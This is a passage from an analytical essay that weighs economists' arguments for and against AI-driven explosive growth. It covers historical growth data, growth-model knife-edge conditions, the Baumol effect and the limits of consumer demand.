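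There are 120 ways to rank five regions, so chance alone would produce a perfect match less than 1% of the time. But the regions with more people were also larger, which gave them more plants and animals to domesticate and more varied societies to learn from. Five cases are too few to separate these causes, and Davidson lists finding a better explanation as a topic for further research. Kremer's finding also bears more on what drives growth than on how growth changed over time. More people may well produce more ideas even if some other obstacle, such as dependence on muscle and firewood for energy, keeps growth low until a society overcomes it.

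Garfinkel tested whether the growth rate had risen in proportion to the size of the world economy since the beginning of farming, which in Roodman's equation means that B equals 1. He examined several data sets, including archaeological ones that he believed economists had not used before, and found almost no evidence that the modern acceleration continued an older trend. The most trustworthy data, if anything, slightly contradicted this idea. When he fitted an equation like Roodman's to population figures from 10,000 BCE onwards, the exponent did not rise significantly above zero until he included data up to about 1750. He thinks a single transition around the industrial revolution fits the data at least as well, though he stresses that he is mostly describing how little is known.

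Roodman objected that Garfinkel's test was too strict. Growth accelerates whenever the exponent B is above zero, so rejecting a value of 1 does not rule out acceleration. Garfinkel agreed that whether B is above zero was the more important question. His regression did not clearly show that it is, which is compatible with steady growth. But he gave the result little weight because the underlying data are so unreliable.

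Christiano argued that throwing out bad data should leave people undecided instead of moving them towards the view that growth rose in steps. A model with three eras, each with its own growth rate, has more adjustable numbers than one continuous curve, so it should fit better. But it fits badly after 1500, where the data are best, because growth rose over several centuries. Garfinkel replied that a transition from farming to industry could easily take that long. He added that population surged in those centuries partly because of a one-off event, the spread of American crops such as maize and the potato to the rest of the world.

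Even the potato's effect is hard to establish from these sources. Guinnane reran a well-known study that credits the potato with raising population in the Old World. The study derived its figures for many African countries by dividing up the atlas's regional totals. When he left those countries out, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

Roodman's own results give the step-change view some support. When he fitted his model to data up to 1700, output as high as 1820's had a p-value of about 0.1, so growth during the industrial revolution was faster than the earlier trend implied, but not implausibly so. Davidson concludes that the feedback between people and ideas probably mattered a great deal over the long run, and that something else also changed around the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, who had prompted Davidson's investigation, wrote in Cold Takes' *A note on historical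 economic growth* that the data are a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with gradual acceleration. The evidence does not support a firmer conclusion, because the data from before about 1500 cannot distinguish the two views and the later data are compatible with both.

If growth did rise in a step, the smooth curve can't be used to predict an explosion, but another step remains possible. Davidson argues that anyone who rules out another step must explain why steps happened before and will not happen again. In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson treated history as a sequence of eras with different growth rates. He extrapolated from the earlier transitions and tentatively predicted another by 2100, after which the world economy would double every two weeks or less. Davidson thinks there have been far too few transitions to predict the next one this way.

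The estimated chance of another step depends heavily on whether one counts years or doublings of GWP. There has been one clear step in the roughly 12,000 years since farming began. At that rate, the chance of another within 80 years is below 1%. If 4 million people in 10,000 BCE each lived on the equivalent of $400 a year, GWP has doubled about sixteen times since then. At 3% annual growth, it would double more than three more times by 2100. One step in sixteen doublings makes the chance of another by 2100 about one in five. Doublings are the better measure if growth depends on accumulated people and ideas, which is close to what the two sides disagree about. Garfinkel concludes only that there is less reason to expect an explosion than the smooth curve suggests.

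### Ratios and differences

Jones accepts that growth accelerated but disputes what Davidson infers from it. He argues that the factor of ten depends entirely on the starting growth rate, which nobody knows well. The table applies his argument to several starting rates.

| Growth before the rise to 3% | Factor of increase | Next growth rate if the factor repeats | Percentage points added |
|---|---|---|---|
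| 0.3% | 10 | 30% | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 30 | 90% | 2.9 |
| 0.03% | 100 | 300% | 2.97 |
| 0% | Infinite | Infinite | 3 |

Small differences in the assumed starting rate change the forecast from 30% to 300%, and a starting rate of zero would make any growth rate look possible. Those differences hardly change the number of percentage points added. Jones therefore thinks history shows that growth can rise by about three points, and a second rise of that size would bring it to about 6%. Nothing in the past resembles a rise of nearly thirty points.

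Davidson agreed that the ratio is sensitive and said he was now less inclined to rely on it. But he defended it with a story about two economists in 1600. The first, who turned out to be right, says that growth has already risen from 0.03% to 0.3%, so nobody should dismiss another tenfold rise. The second replies that the ratio is unreliable, that history shows an increase of only about 0.3 percentage points, and that 3% growth would be crazy because the economy would double in 25 years.

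The story is effective against Jones's alternative of counting percentage points, which would have led an economist in 1600 to expect growth of at most about 0.6%. Growth later reached five times that. But Davidson chose a starting date from which the ratio argument turned out to be right. An economist who made the same argument in 1920, after growth had reached 3%, would have seen no sign of 30% over the next century. The story also assumes that growth rose from 0.03% to 0.3% before 1600, which the population data cannot establish. If growth had been flat until then, the first economist would have had no precedent to cite, but the second would still have been wrong to rule out 3%. The story is therefore a good reason not to treat unprecedented growth as impossible, but it is weak support for 30% in particular.

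Davidson's other defence was that the starting rate should be one that human societies kept up while GWP doubled several times in a row, which would exclude zero and other arbitrarily low values. By his own figures, however, 0.03% passes this test more easily than 0.3%. At 0.03% a year, output doubles every 2,300 years, so there was time for about five doublings between 10,000 BCE and 1500. At 0.3% it doubles every 230 years, but by Davidson's estimates growth reached that rate only around 1400 and was far higher by 1900. Starting from 0.03% implies that growth could next reach 300%.

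A third tenfold rise before 2100 would also have to happen faster than either of the first two. Davidson replies that the record gives reason to expect this, because the first rise took about 6,000 years and the second took a few centuries. Someone in 1700 who expected the next rise to take millennia, as the last had, would have been badly wrong. But this pattern is based on only two intervals, and the length of the longer one comes from the least reliable part of the data.

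### How much growth 30% would be

Jones also considers what 30% annual growth in income per person would mean. After 25 years, people would be about 1,000 times richer (more exactly, about 700 times). All the progress in human history has raised American incomes to about 100 times the level needed to survive. Jones finds it hard to imagine the economy matching that progress, from the first tools to aeroplanes and open-heart surgery, ten times over in 25 years.

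The comparison looks different when progress is measured in doublings, as growth rates measure it.

| Change | Increase | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| American income per person, from the survival floor to today | 100-fold | 6.6 |
| GWP since 10,000 BCE | About 50,000-fold | About 16 |
| 10 years at 30% | 14-fold | 3.8 |
| 25 years at 30% | About 700-fold | 9.5 |
| 100 years at 30% | About 250 billion-fold | 38 |

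Jones's "ten times over" compares amounts of income. Measured in doublings, 25 years of 30% growth amount to about one and a half times the whole rise from the survival floor, which is still astonishing for so short a period.

Davidson made a different correction, pointing out that income per person rose very little between 10,000 BCE and 1500 while the population grew by orders of magnitude. A comparison based on income per person therefore leaves out most of what early inventors achieved, which GWP captures by including the output of the extra people. Measured by GWP, 25 years of 30% growth would contain about 60% as many doublings as there have been since farming began.

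Davidson preferred to say that ten years at 30% would pack in the technological progress of the past hundred years, when growth was about 3%. Ten years of 30% growth multiplies output about fourteenfold, which takes 89 years at 3%. The economist Matt Clancy uses nearly the same figure as an objection in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with the researcher Tamay Besiroglu. He says it took 90 years to get from covered wagons to rockets, and explosive growth would squeeze that much progress into a decade. Davidson's comparison makes the task look somewhat easier than it is, because part of the 3% came from population growth. Income per person in the leading economies grew by only about 2% a year, and at that rate a fourteenfold rise takes more than 130 years.

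Jones called Davidson's point about population fair and said he might have overstated his own. He also acknowledged that his choice of 25 years had been arbitrary. At 30% annual growth, incomes would rise tenfold about every nine years and be some 250 billion times higher after a century, which he considers practically the same as a mathematical singularity. He therefore finds a decade of such growth more plausible than a sustained run.

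This brings Jones closer to Davidson than their first exchange suggests. Davidson's appendix gave a probability for explosive growth lasting more than ten years, and a decade of 30% growth would fall just short of that. Jones still gave no probability, and Davidson agreed that such growth becomes less plausible the longer one imagines it continuing.

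## Whether growth models fitted to the past can predict this change

Even with perfect figures for the past twelve thousand years, forecasters would still have to choose how to use them. They can extend a curve, assuming that growth will keep rising, or hold steady, as it has in the past. They can also estimate a model by writing equations for the causes of growth (people have ideas, and ideas make it possible to feed more people), choosing the parameters that best fit past data, and running the equations forward. Or they can use a model conditionally, changing one of its assumptions and working out what follows, as in the claim "If AI replaces labour, growth will accelerate."

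A curve fitted to past growth is a good guide only if the pattern continues, and the curve doesn't explain why it would. A model estimated from past data works if the same causes keep operating with the same strength. A conditional claim about what would happen if the causes changed can still hold when they do. But it gives no date, and its equations have to hold in an economy that nobody has observed.

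In the Open Philanthropy report, Davidson extends a curve when he points out that growth has already risen tenfold twice. The report also discusses Roodman's forecast of explosive growth, which comes from an estimated model and has a median date of 2043. Davidson argues that nobody should trust this forecast by default, because the model assumes that extra output leads to extra people, and in rich countries this stopped around 1880. He would trust it only if AI could replace workers. His main claim depends on that condition, so objections to extrapolation weaken it less than they first seem to.

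### Growth laws and giant animals

Korinek warns that growth models describe "emergent phenomena that we don't fully understand". An emergent phenomenon arises from the interaction of many parts, as GWP arises from the decisions of billions of people. Economists can describe the overall pattern without knowing what sustains it or how long it will last. Korinek thinks it may even be a coincidence that growth has been roughly exponential for two hundred years.

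He illustrates this with the size of living things. For billions of years every organism was a single cell, and size hardly changed. Then much larger, multicellular organisms appeared, and eventually dinosaurs. Anyone who fitted a curve to this history could have found super-exponential growth and predicted animals tall enough to grasp the moon.

A list of fossil sizes does not explain why this never happened. An animal that doubles in height and keeps its proportions weighs eight times as much, but its leg bones can carry only four times the load, because their strength depends on their cross-section. A biologist who knew this would have forecast better than one with a longer series of measurements. But the example counts equally against forecasts of steady growth, because an observer of the first few billion years would have seen no sign that anything much larger than a cell was possible.

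Korinek also suggests that several unrelated causes may have combined to produce past growth rates. Accounts of twentieth-century growth show how this could happen. Davidson cites an estimate by John Fernald and Charles Jones that the rising share of people in research accounts for 58% of growth since 1950, and better education for another 20%. Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues, using a different method, attribute more than 20% of the rise in incomes to a better match between people's talents and their jobs, as women and people of colour entered professions that had largely excluded them. None of these changes can continue for ever, and no known force makes them add up to 2% a year, so the steady growth of American incomes may be a coincidence.

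This doubt applies to estimated models as well as to curves. When Roodman fitted his model to data starting a million years ago, instead of in 10,000 BCE, it fitted badly and implied a 98% chance that civilisation would eventually collapse. Davidson replies that the model should not apply so far back, because growth in it depends on ideas spreading, and people have had language for only 50,000 to 150,000 years. This defence is reasonable, but it implies that the equations hold only within an era, and AI that could replace workers might well begin a new one.

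Korinek would therefore put some weight on exponential growth, some on super-exponential growth, and "significant weight" on the possibility that none of the known relationships will hold. Davidson agreed, and his estimates make some allowance for that last possibility. He puts the chance that robots able to replace workers would bring explosive growth at 80%, before accounting for unforeseen obstacles. Most of the other 20% represents cases in which no existing theory describes such an economy well. He then reduces the 80% by a quarter, to 60%, for those obstacles. If he raised the 20% to 50%, and growth never exploded in any of those cases, the final estimate would be about 38%. That is still slightly above the one third that the main text of his report relies on, so giving Korinek's objection this much weight would not change the report's conclusion.

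### A break in the rules

Korinek explains the industrial revolution as a structural break, a change in the relationships within the economy. Davidson mentions a model of this type by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott. In their model, production at first depends heavily on land, whose quantity is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the last. Once technology is good enough, firms switch to methods that need less land, and growth rises.

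A curve fitted to the centuries before the switch would have missed it. Korinek argues similarly that if AI that replaces labour would be a structural break, nobody can use the existing growth process to predict when it will arrive. Roodman's date of 2043 is therefore not a forecast of when such AI will exist. Karnofsky, in Cold Takes, guesses that an extrapolation based on distinct eras, each with its own growth rate, would still show a good chance of explosive growth this century. But that extrapolation also extends a past pattern, and it is based on only a handful of eras.

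The industrial revolution may also be a poor model for the next break in growth. In *Industry 4.0?* (2023), Growiec asks whether the digital revolution is a fourth industrial revolution or an entirely different kind of event. He describes the technologies of the industrial revolution as expanding people's capacity for physical action, which is not what computers mainly do.

A break can still lead to acceleration. Growth rises in Hansen and Prescott's model because an input that cannot be increased by investing output becomes less important, and AI that replaced workers would make labour less important in the same way. This fits the general condition that Korinek urged Davidson to use, which is increasing returns to all accumulable inputs together. Korinek told him to ask whether it holds now and whether it will hold in the future. He thought that treating advanced AI as labour might be "tenuous",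 and his condition does not require it. Davidson adopted the condition and also explained more clearly which inputs a model accounts for and which it takes as given.

A simplified version of Roodman's model shows what the condition demands. Suppose that output pays for research, and that φ measures, as before, how existing technology affects further discovery. Let e be the combined exponent on all the accumulable inputs except technology. Growth accelerates if

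e > −φ / (1 − φ)

If capital is the only such input and e is one third, φ has to be above −0.5. If machines can replace workers and only land remains fixed, e might be 0.9, and φ only has to be above −9. Davidson takes −3 as a cautious estimate of φ, which means the economy fails the test today but would pass it after full automation.

Korinek thought growth models were most useful to forecasters for tracking whether the economy is getting closer to meeting this condition. If the approach were gradual, technology would have become steadily better at replacing labour over the past two centuries, but he saw no clear sign of this in the data. William Nordhaus looked for similar signs in American figures up to about 2014, including wages, productivity and capital's share of income. Five of his seven tests pointed away from explosive growth. The other two found trends towards it, but these were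 so slow that simple extrapolation would put it around 2100. Davidson counted this as evidence against explosive growth before 2040, but it hardly changed his view of the years after 2050. Nordhaus's data end before today's AI systems existed, and such figures might show little sign of a sudden break beforehand.

### Which forecast needs defending

Vollrath objected that Davidson treated explosive growth as the natural extrapolation from the past and then looked for reasons to doubt it. Vollrath would start from growth of 1–4% a year, the range since about 1850, and require Davidson to show how growth could leave that range. He argued that the long-run curve has no theory behind it, whereas economists have built their growth models on plausible mechanisms and find it very hard to make them produce explosive growth.

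Vollrath's daughter tripled her weight in her first year. If a 7-pound baby kept tripling her weight every year, she would weigh 189 pounds at three and about 2.7 billion pounds at 18. His daughter weighs barely more than 100 pounds. Biologists can explain why children's growth slows, and he notes that their explanations involve delicate balances of their own, such as hormone levels that have to be just right. Those explanations still predict an adult's weight far better than the extrapolation does.

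This is a good argument against extending any curve. The curve in the example has a constant growth rate, so the argument counts against assuming 2% growth for ever as well as against assuming acceleration. Vollrath accepts this, saying that someone in 1750 would have predicted zero growth, so he cannot extend 1–4% without a justification. Economists are also worse placed than biologists, who have seen billions of children grow up, because there is only one world economy. A preference for mechanisms also favours Davidson's conditional claim, which rests on a mechanism. Vollrath called AI in research the best argument for explosive growth.

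Davidson replied that he had meant to contrast two possible defaults, the steady growth of the past 150 years and the rising growth of the past 10,000, and he edited the abstract to make this clearer. Vollrath answered that the problem was mild and suggested opening with the steady 2% growth. The published report presents the steady trend first. It gives that trend more weight for the near future and gives the 10,000-year trend increasing weight for later dates. Jones, who also reviewed the final version, found its treatment of both the historical patterns and the growth models balanced.

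Davidson and Vollrath still disagree about the burden of proof. Davidson argues that anyone who wants to rule out explosive growth must reject every theory that makes it plausible. This is fair as long as he claims only that the probability is above 10%. If he claimed that explosive growth was likely, he would need to make the positive case that Vollrath asked for.

Standard forecasts cannot decide the matter, because most of them assume steady growth. Two that Davidson examined use the equation

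g = μ + u

Here g is growth in income per person, μ is a fixed average, and u is a fluctuation that averages zero in the long run. In both forecasts, average growth to 2100 is about 2%, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Growth of 30% would then be more than 25 standard deviations from the average, and so practically impossible. But μ is fixed in the equation, so the forecasters had excluded explosive growth before they looked at any data. More elaborate models usually exclude it too, by assuming that technology in the leading economies improves at a constant rate.

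The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) cites work by the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that productivity rises by constant amounts instead of constant percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, growth is 2% at first and 1% after fifty years. In 130 years of American data, Philippon finds only one change of pace, around 1930, after factories had adopted electricity on a large scale. If this pattern continues, the growth rate will slowly decline, with an occasional step up. The essay predicts that AI will provide such a step, perhaps a dramatic one, but finds sustained growth of 30% hard to imagine.

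### Growth on a knife-edge

Davidson has a theoretical reason to doubt that steady growth will last. In most models built to explain technological progress, growth stays exponential only if some parameter takes one exact value, which economists call a knife-edge condition. In the ideas equation, dA/dt = A^φ·X, if the number of researchers, X, is constant, technology grows at a steady percentage only when φ is exactly 1. The growth rate falls toward zero if φ is below 1, and rises if φ is above 1 until technology becomes infinite at a definite date.

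There is no obvious reason for φ to equal 1. Old discoveries help researchers make new ones, while the easy discoveries run out, and these two effects have little to do with each other. Davidson says that expecting them to cancel exactly is like breaking one tennis player's arm and the opponent's leg and expecting the injuries to balance. Robert Solow, a founder of growth theory, wrote that counting on such luck in a similar model meant believing in the tooth fairy.

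Growiec's 2007 theorem extends the problem to a wide class of models, and more complicated equations do not remove it. The theorem does not show that all such exact conditions are implausible, and Growiec agreed with this in private discussions with Davidson. Constant returns to labour, capital and land together is also an exact condition, but there is good reason to believe it because a firm can build a copy of its factory. In Galor and Weil's model, growth stays steady because faster growth leads parents to have fewer children, which slows growth again.

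The economist Pietro Peretto tried to avoid exact conditions in a model published in 2020. In this model, investment in firms' technology has increasing returns, which on its own would make growth explode. But people also start new firms, which spreads the investment more thinly, and market incentives bring in just enough of them to keep growth exponential. Growiec told Davidson that the model must have a knife-edge condition somewhere, perhaps one Peretto had not noticed. Davidson suspected it was the assumption that the fixed cost of running a firm is exactly proportional to technology. Peretto confirmed that growth would not be exponential if the cost rose with technology to the power of 0.9.

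Vollrath answers that the criticism applies to older models that few economists still use. In the semi-endogenous models that have replaced them, φ can take any value below 1, and productivity growth depends on the number of people doing research. The theory holds whether or not that number grows exponentially.

Davidson largely agrees. He gives a probability of about 75% that semi-endogenous models explain recent growth. He calls exponential population growth their knife-edge condition, but a much less troubling one, because the population grew roughly exponentially over the past century. The two men differ mainly over the label, and both expect these models to predict slower growth as population growth declines. The reason, according to Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003), is that permanent growth in such models depends entirely on population, since it is hard to think of anything else that could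 keep growing without the economy producing it. Still, progress need not stop when the population stops growing. Groth, Koch and Steger (2006), in *Rethinking the Concept of Long-Run Economic Growth*, allow for zero population growth in Charles Jones's model and argue that economists need a broader concept of regular growth, one not limited to exponential growth.

Korinek points out that any theory that makes predictions has to restrict what can happen, as Newtonian physics does very severely, so he does not regard knife-edges as a special defect. He asks only whether the restrictions are plausible and fit the evidence. Growiec (2010), in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, supports him by proving that requiring an economy to follow any given regular pattern, such as growth by roughly equal amounts or an S-shaped curve that levels off, imposes at least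 one knife-edge assumption. In the exponential case, Growiec attributes the difficulty to the assumption of exponential growth itself rather than to flaws in particular models. By the same reasoning, a smooth accelerating curve of Roodman's kind also needs an exact condition, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer it to steady 2% growth.

One weakness of the comparison with physics is that physicists can measure their exponents. Gravity weakens with the square of distance, and astronomers would notice a small deviation from this rule in the orbits of the planets. Davidson, however, derives values of the exponent φ as far apart as −2.1 and −3 from a single study, depending on the model he uses.

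Foundation for American Innovation turns the charge against Davidson, calling explosive growth "a trivial consequence of these knife-edge dynamics". In the simplest model, output grows steadily if returns to capital are exactly constant, and accelerates towards infinity if they are even slightly higher. But growth accelerates for any returns above constant, just as it does for any φ above −9 in the example of full automation, so explosive growth is not a knife-edge case.

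The same essay has a better objection, which does apply to the conditional claim. Economists have estimated returns to scale only in the current economy, and those estimates may not hold in a radically different one. Davidson concedes something similar about semi-endogenous models. He says that accumulable inputs have not had increasing returns in the modern period, so the models' success in explaining that period is weak evidence about what happens when those inputs do have increasing returns.

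A small departure of φ from 1 makes little difference over a century. With a constant number of researchers, the ideas equation implies that 1/g, where g is the growth rate, changes by (1 − φ) every year. At 2% growth, 1/g is 50. If φ is 0, 1/g rises to 130 after 80 years, and growth falls to about 0.8%.

| φ | Growth after 80 years, starting from 2% | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | Infinite after 100 years |
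| 1.1 | 2.4% | Infinite after 500 years |
| 1 | 2% | Steady for ever |
| 0.9 | 1.7% | Fades very slowly |
| 0 | 0.8% | Fades |
| −1 | 0.5% | Fades faster |

An economy that misses the exact value by a tenth in either direction would look almost steady until 2100. The theorem is about what happens eventually, so it has little bearing on this century. The case for a slowdown by 2100 comes from evidence that φ is well below 1 and from the United Nations' population projections. Davidson calls the knife-edge argument "not a core part" of his case. It made him more confident that growth will slow without advanced AI, and it widened the range of futures he found plausible. If Vollrath and Korinek are right about the argument, steady growth becomes somewhat more likely in a world without advanced AI, but the claim about what would happen with advanced AI is unaffected.

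### What other economists expect

Davidson considers the 2018 survey of growth experts by Peter Christensen and colleagues the most compelling evidence against explosive growth among the standard forecasts. Other economists had nominated the respondents, who worked in a range of fields. Their average forecast was 2.1% growth, and a bell curve fitted to their combined answers has a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points, so growth of 30% would be about 25 standard deviations above the average.

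That comparison may make the respondents seem more doubtful about explosive growth than they were. The survey asked about average growth until 2100, and a short burst of fast growth barely changes a long average. If income per person grew by 2% a year for 70 years and by 30% a year for ten, the average over the 80 years would be about 5.1%. A single year at 30% would raise the average only to 2.3%. Still, under the fitted curve, the chance of an average above 5.1% is only about 1 in 300. Davidson notes that experts tend to make such ranges too narrow, but the respondents did not expect even a decade of explosive growth.

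Others have since surveyed economists directly about AI and growth, and Trammell has worked on such a survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. He warns against reading too much into the answers. Some people ask about growth because they want to know how much AI could disrupt politics or endanger humanity. He used to think growth was tightly linked to these risks, but now thinks the link is much looser. An economist who predicts modest GDP growth may still expect AI to change the world a great deal.

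About five years after his first survey of the literature, Trammell gave his own overall view. He thinks it much more likely than not that sufficiently advanced AI would eventually push GWP growth above about 10% a year, the fastest that East Asian economies have sustained while catching up with richer countries. He also considers radically faster growth plausible, because most models predict that growth would keep rising if capital could replace labour well enough, and he has found no strong argument for ruling this out. But he is not confident that it would happen. His view is close to Davidson's, and well above Vollrath's estimate of about 0%.

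Trammell's main reservation is about GDP itself, and it gives him another objection to arguing from the distant past. He suggests that before modern times people in effect produced a single good, the bundle of food, clothing and other necessities that keeps one person alive. Growth meant making more of these bundles for a larger population. People today spend much of any extra income on new kinds of goods, which can hold down measured growth, as in his string quartet example. He admits that the contrast is imperfect, since early farmers also invented new tools. But if he is broadly right, AI could restart the old feedback loop between ideas and output, and production could accelerate as it did before 1880, without GDP accelerating in the same way.

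## What people would buy as they grew richer

In Trammell's string quartet example, measured growth falls because people spend a growing share of their money on the thing whose supply grows slowly. Vollrath makes a similar argument in his review that doesn't require a new invention. He names it as one of two major considerations missing from Davidson's report; the other is that richer people might work less. The argument concerns only what people want to buy, and he says it has nothing to do with how research works or whether growth models need exact parameter values.

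In his shorter account, Davidson allows that some sectors may speed up more than others. Fundamental physics, for instance, might advance no faster than today, as long as total growth is ten times faster. Vollrath replies that uneven progress may "eat itself", because the sectors that grow fastest make up a shrinking share of the total.

### How a fast-improving product loses its weight

Like output growth, an economy's productivity growth is an average weighted by shares of spending. Suppose people spend half their money on product A, which improves by 50% a year, and half on product B, which improves by 10%. Average growth is then about 28%. (It is slightly below 30% because growth compounds, so the average comes from multiplying 1.5 by 1.1 and taking the square root.)

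A also gets cheaper relative to B. After ten years its relative price has fallen to about a twenty-second of what it was. How people respond depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, here between two things they consume:

spending on A / spending on B = (price of A / price of B)^(1−σ)

With σ = ½, although A has become 22 times cheaper, people buy only about 4.7 times as much of it for each unit of B, so they spend about a fifth as much on A as on B.

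| | At the start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of A relative to B | 1 | 1/22 | 1/494 |
| A's share of spending | 50% | 17% | 4% |
| Average growth | 28% | 16% | 11.5% |

After twenty years, A is still improving by 50% a year, but people spend little of their budgets on it, so average growth is approaching B's 10%. Total output has risen about 25-fold. If people had kept splitting their spending equally between A and B, it would have risen 150-fold.

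The faster A improves, the sooner growth falls to B's rate. In Vollrath's extreme case, A doubles every year and B does not improve. With σ = ½, average growth starts at 41%, drops to 11% after five years and is about 2% after ten.

### What people have bought so far

Vollrath uses refrigerators as an example. Factories have become very good at making them, but people don't buy ten or twelve each. They spend more on services instead, such as holidays, surgery and classes. Manufacturing has therefore shrunk as a share of output, even though its productivity has risen much faster than that of services. Davidson describes the same process in farming, which was once a very large part of GDP. Farming became so productive that people in rich countries have plenty of food, and further gains now have little effect on total growth.

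Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth*, uses artificial light as an example. Lighting a home cost a day's wage in 1800, and by the 1990s the real price of light had fallen by a factor of 40,000. A reader commented that each person now uses about 13,000 times as much light. If so, spending on light per person fell by two-thirds while incomes rose many times over. Demand for light had a limit, but that limit was thousands of times higher than what anyone bought in 1800.

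Economists call this shift of spending towards slowly improving sectors the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, measured how much it has slowed productivity growth in the United States, where services now make up about four-fifths of the economy. Total factor productivity grew by 0.57% a year between 1949 and 2019. It would have grown by 0.81% a year if every industry had kept its early post-war share of the economy. The slowdown was modest partly because productivity growth differed little between sectors. Labour productivity rose by about 2% a year in goods and 1.2% in services, a gap of about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 40 between the products in Vollrath's example.

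Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, estimated σ between agriculture, manufacturing and services. They found 0.26 using data on American households' spending and 0.57 using data from 39 countries. Their other estimates range from 0.2 to a little over 0.6, so these broad categories are clearly complements, as Vollrath supposed. The table uses different values of σ between his two products.

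| σ | Average growth after 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 (American households) | 13% | 10% |
| 0.57 (39 countries) | 17% | 12% |
| 1 | 28% | 28% |
| 1.5 | 42% | 48% |

Rising incomes contributed more to the historical shift than relative prices did, however. Comin and colleagues also estimated how people's spending changes when they get richer but prices stay the same. When an average American household spends 1% more in total, it spends about 0.4% more on food at home, 0.8% more on manufactured goods and 1.2% more on services. Such income effects account for over 73% of the within-country movement of workers between sectors predicted by their model.

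This weakens Vollrath's claim that the slowest-improving product eventually determines the growth rate. When σ is below 1, price effects always shift spending towards products that improve slowly, but income effects shift it towards luxuries, which may improve slowly or quickly. Suppose productivity grows by 3% a year in services and 2% in manufacturing, and both use capital equally. Under the estimates for American households, services would still come to dominate spending, because people want them so much more as they get richer, and average growth would rise towards 3%. Luxuries have mostly improved slowly so far, and whether that continues depends on what AI can do in hospitals and schools.

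Productivity growth also differs greatly among services. Duernecker and colleagues divided them into a fast group, including telecommunications and air travel, where productivity rose by 2.35% a year, and a slow group, including hospitals, schools and restaurants, where it rose by 0.33%. They found that the two groups were substitutes. After about 1970, the price of slow services rose at an increasing rate, and their share of spending on services stopped rising. In their model, people mostly stop buying slow services if those improve too slowly, so growth never falls to zero.

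They therefore expect the Baumol effect to slow US growth less in future than it has so far. Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez (2021) also expect the effect to fade quickly in the United States, but not in Europe, where some services with slow productivity growth are expanding strongly. These findings are the best evidence against Vollrath's extreme case, but they come from services whose productivity growth rates differ by only about two percentage points a year. Nobody has observed what people would buy if one of these services improved by 50%.

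### Three exceptions

Vollrath says he could be wrong if AI speeds up every product, if people treat products as substitutes, or if AI invents new ones.

An economy would tend towards 20% growth if even its slowest-improving product improved by 20% a year. Vollrath doubts this will happen, because he can't see what AI would improve about a massage or an exercise class, and he does not want dinner out with his wife to be more efficient. He also speculates that people will deliberately turn to making things by hand and use the inefficiency as a selling point. American restaurants and bars may be an early case. Their measured labour productivity has fallen by 0.5% a year since the war, although Duernecker and colleagues point out that statisticians may count the extra staff in a better restaurant without counting the improvement in the meal.

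Such products could eventually hold growth down, but perhaps not soon. In Davidson's example of human carers, rapid growth in everything else can make GDP explode while people spend little on carers. The explosion ends once carers take up a large share of spending. The next table assumes that hand-made products never improve, that everything else improves by 50% a year, and that σ is ½.

| Initial share of spending on hand-made products | Growth at the start | Time with growth above 30% | Rise in output over that time |
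|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22% | None | – |
| 10% | 44% | 8 years | 12-fold |
| 1% | 49% | 20 years | 1,200-fold |

The outcome depends mainly on how much of the economy AI can speed up at the start. Today's slow services include hospitals, schools and most of government, which together make up far more than a tenth of American output. AI would therefore have to transform most of them before the second row applied.

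Vollrath is less definite about this than his estimate of about 0% suggests. He is sure that productivity will reach a maximum, but he accepts that it could be 100 or 1,000 times today's level, and decades or centuries away. At 30% growth a year, output would rise 100-fold in nearly 18 years and 1,000-fold in about 26. If the limit is that high, demand alone cannot justify an estimate near zero, and he has to rely on people working less or on the drag starting early.

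Davidson adds that even if many people prefer human work, a single group content with machine-made versions could grow explosively and eventually dominate GWP. This is a good reply to the prediction about hand-made goods, but it doesn't answer the broader objection, because members of that group would also have to keep wanting more of what machines make.

If products are substitutes, people instead spend more on whatever becomes cheap, and growth rises towards the rate of the fastest-growing product, as in the row for σ = 1.5 above. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) models a developing economy in which cheaper AI from abroad lets registered firms cut their prices. When consumers switch easily between these firms and informal traders, the gains are largest and both sectors expand. But a registered firm and an informal trader may sell nearly the same thing. Vollrath accepts that people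 substitute readily between kinds of shoes, but doubts that they do so between shoes and live concerts. The estimates for broad categories support him, except within services.

Of the exceptions, new products have the strongest historical support. The first commercial mobile phone went on sale in 1983 for about $10,000, and by 2021 about 3.5 billion people used smartphones, according to Davidson. Imas lists air conditioning, international travel, cosmetic surgery and video games as products and services that earlier generations never imagined wanting, and suggests that AI could add virtual reality and life extension. Economists have treated new demand as a source of growth in its own right. *New Demand Economics* (2025) cites work by Aoki and Yoshikawa on how new demand arises as old demand is saturated, and adds that education can change what people value.

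Vollrath thinks a new product would keep growth high "at least for a while". But the product would have to improve quickly after its launch, as phones and video games did. A new kind of surgery or travel that needs a lot of human labour would add to the drag on growth. Any product that improves quickly will also come to account for a smaller share of spending. In the example of A and B, spending on A halves relative to spending on B about every four and a half years. To keep growth near its initial rate, AI would have to create major new categories of consumption about twice a decade.

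### If everyone lived like a billionaire

All of this could be true even if everyone still wanted more of something. But Vollrath also believes that people would run out of reasons to consume more, and he quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok: "The growth rate in heaven is zero."

Davidson replied that most people are still far from rich enough for this objection to apply. Average income in the world is about a sixth of the American average, so GWP could rise sixfold just by everyone catching up. Vollrath called this a good counter-argument, since billions of people still lack the durable goods of rich countries. He thought everyone would reach that point fairly soon at 30% growth, but then allowed that it might still be 100 years away. His first remark fits the arithmetic better, since a sixfold rise takes about seven years at 30% growth and would take a century only if growth were about 1.8%.

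Davidson then pointed to people who already have 10 to 1,000 times the average American income. If everyone reached those levels, GWP would rise 60-fold to 6,000-fold, which is enough for 16 to 33 years of 30% annual growth.

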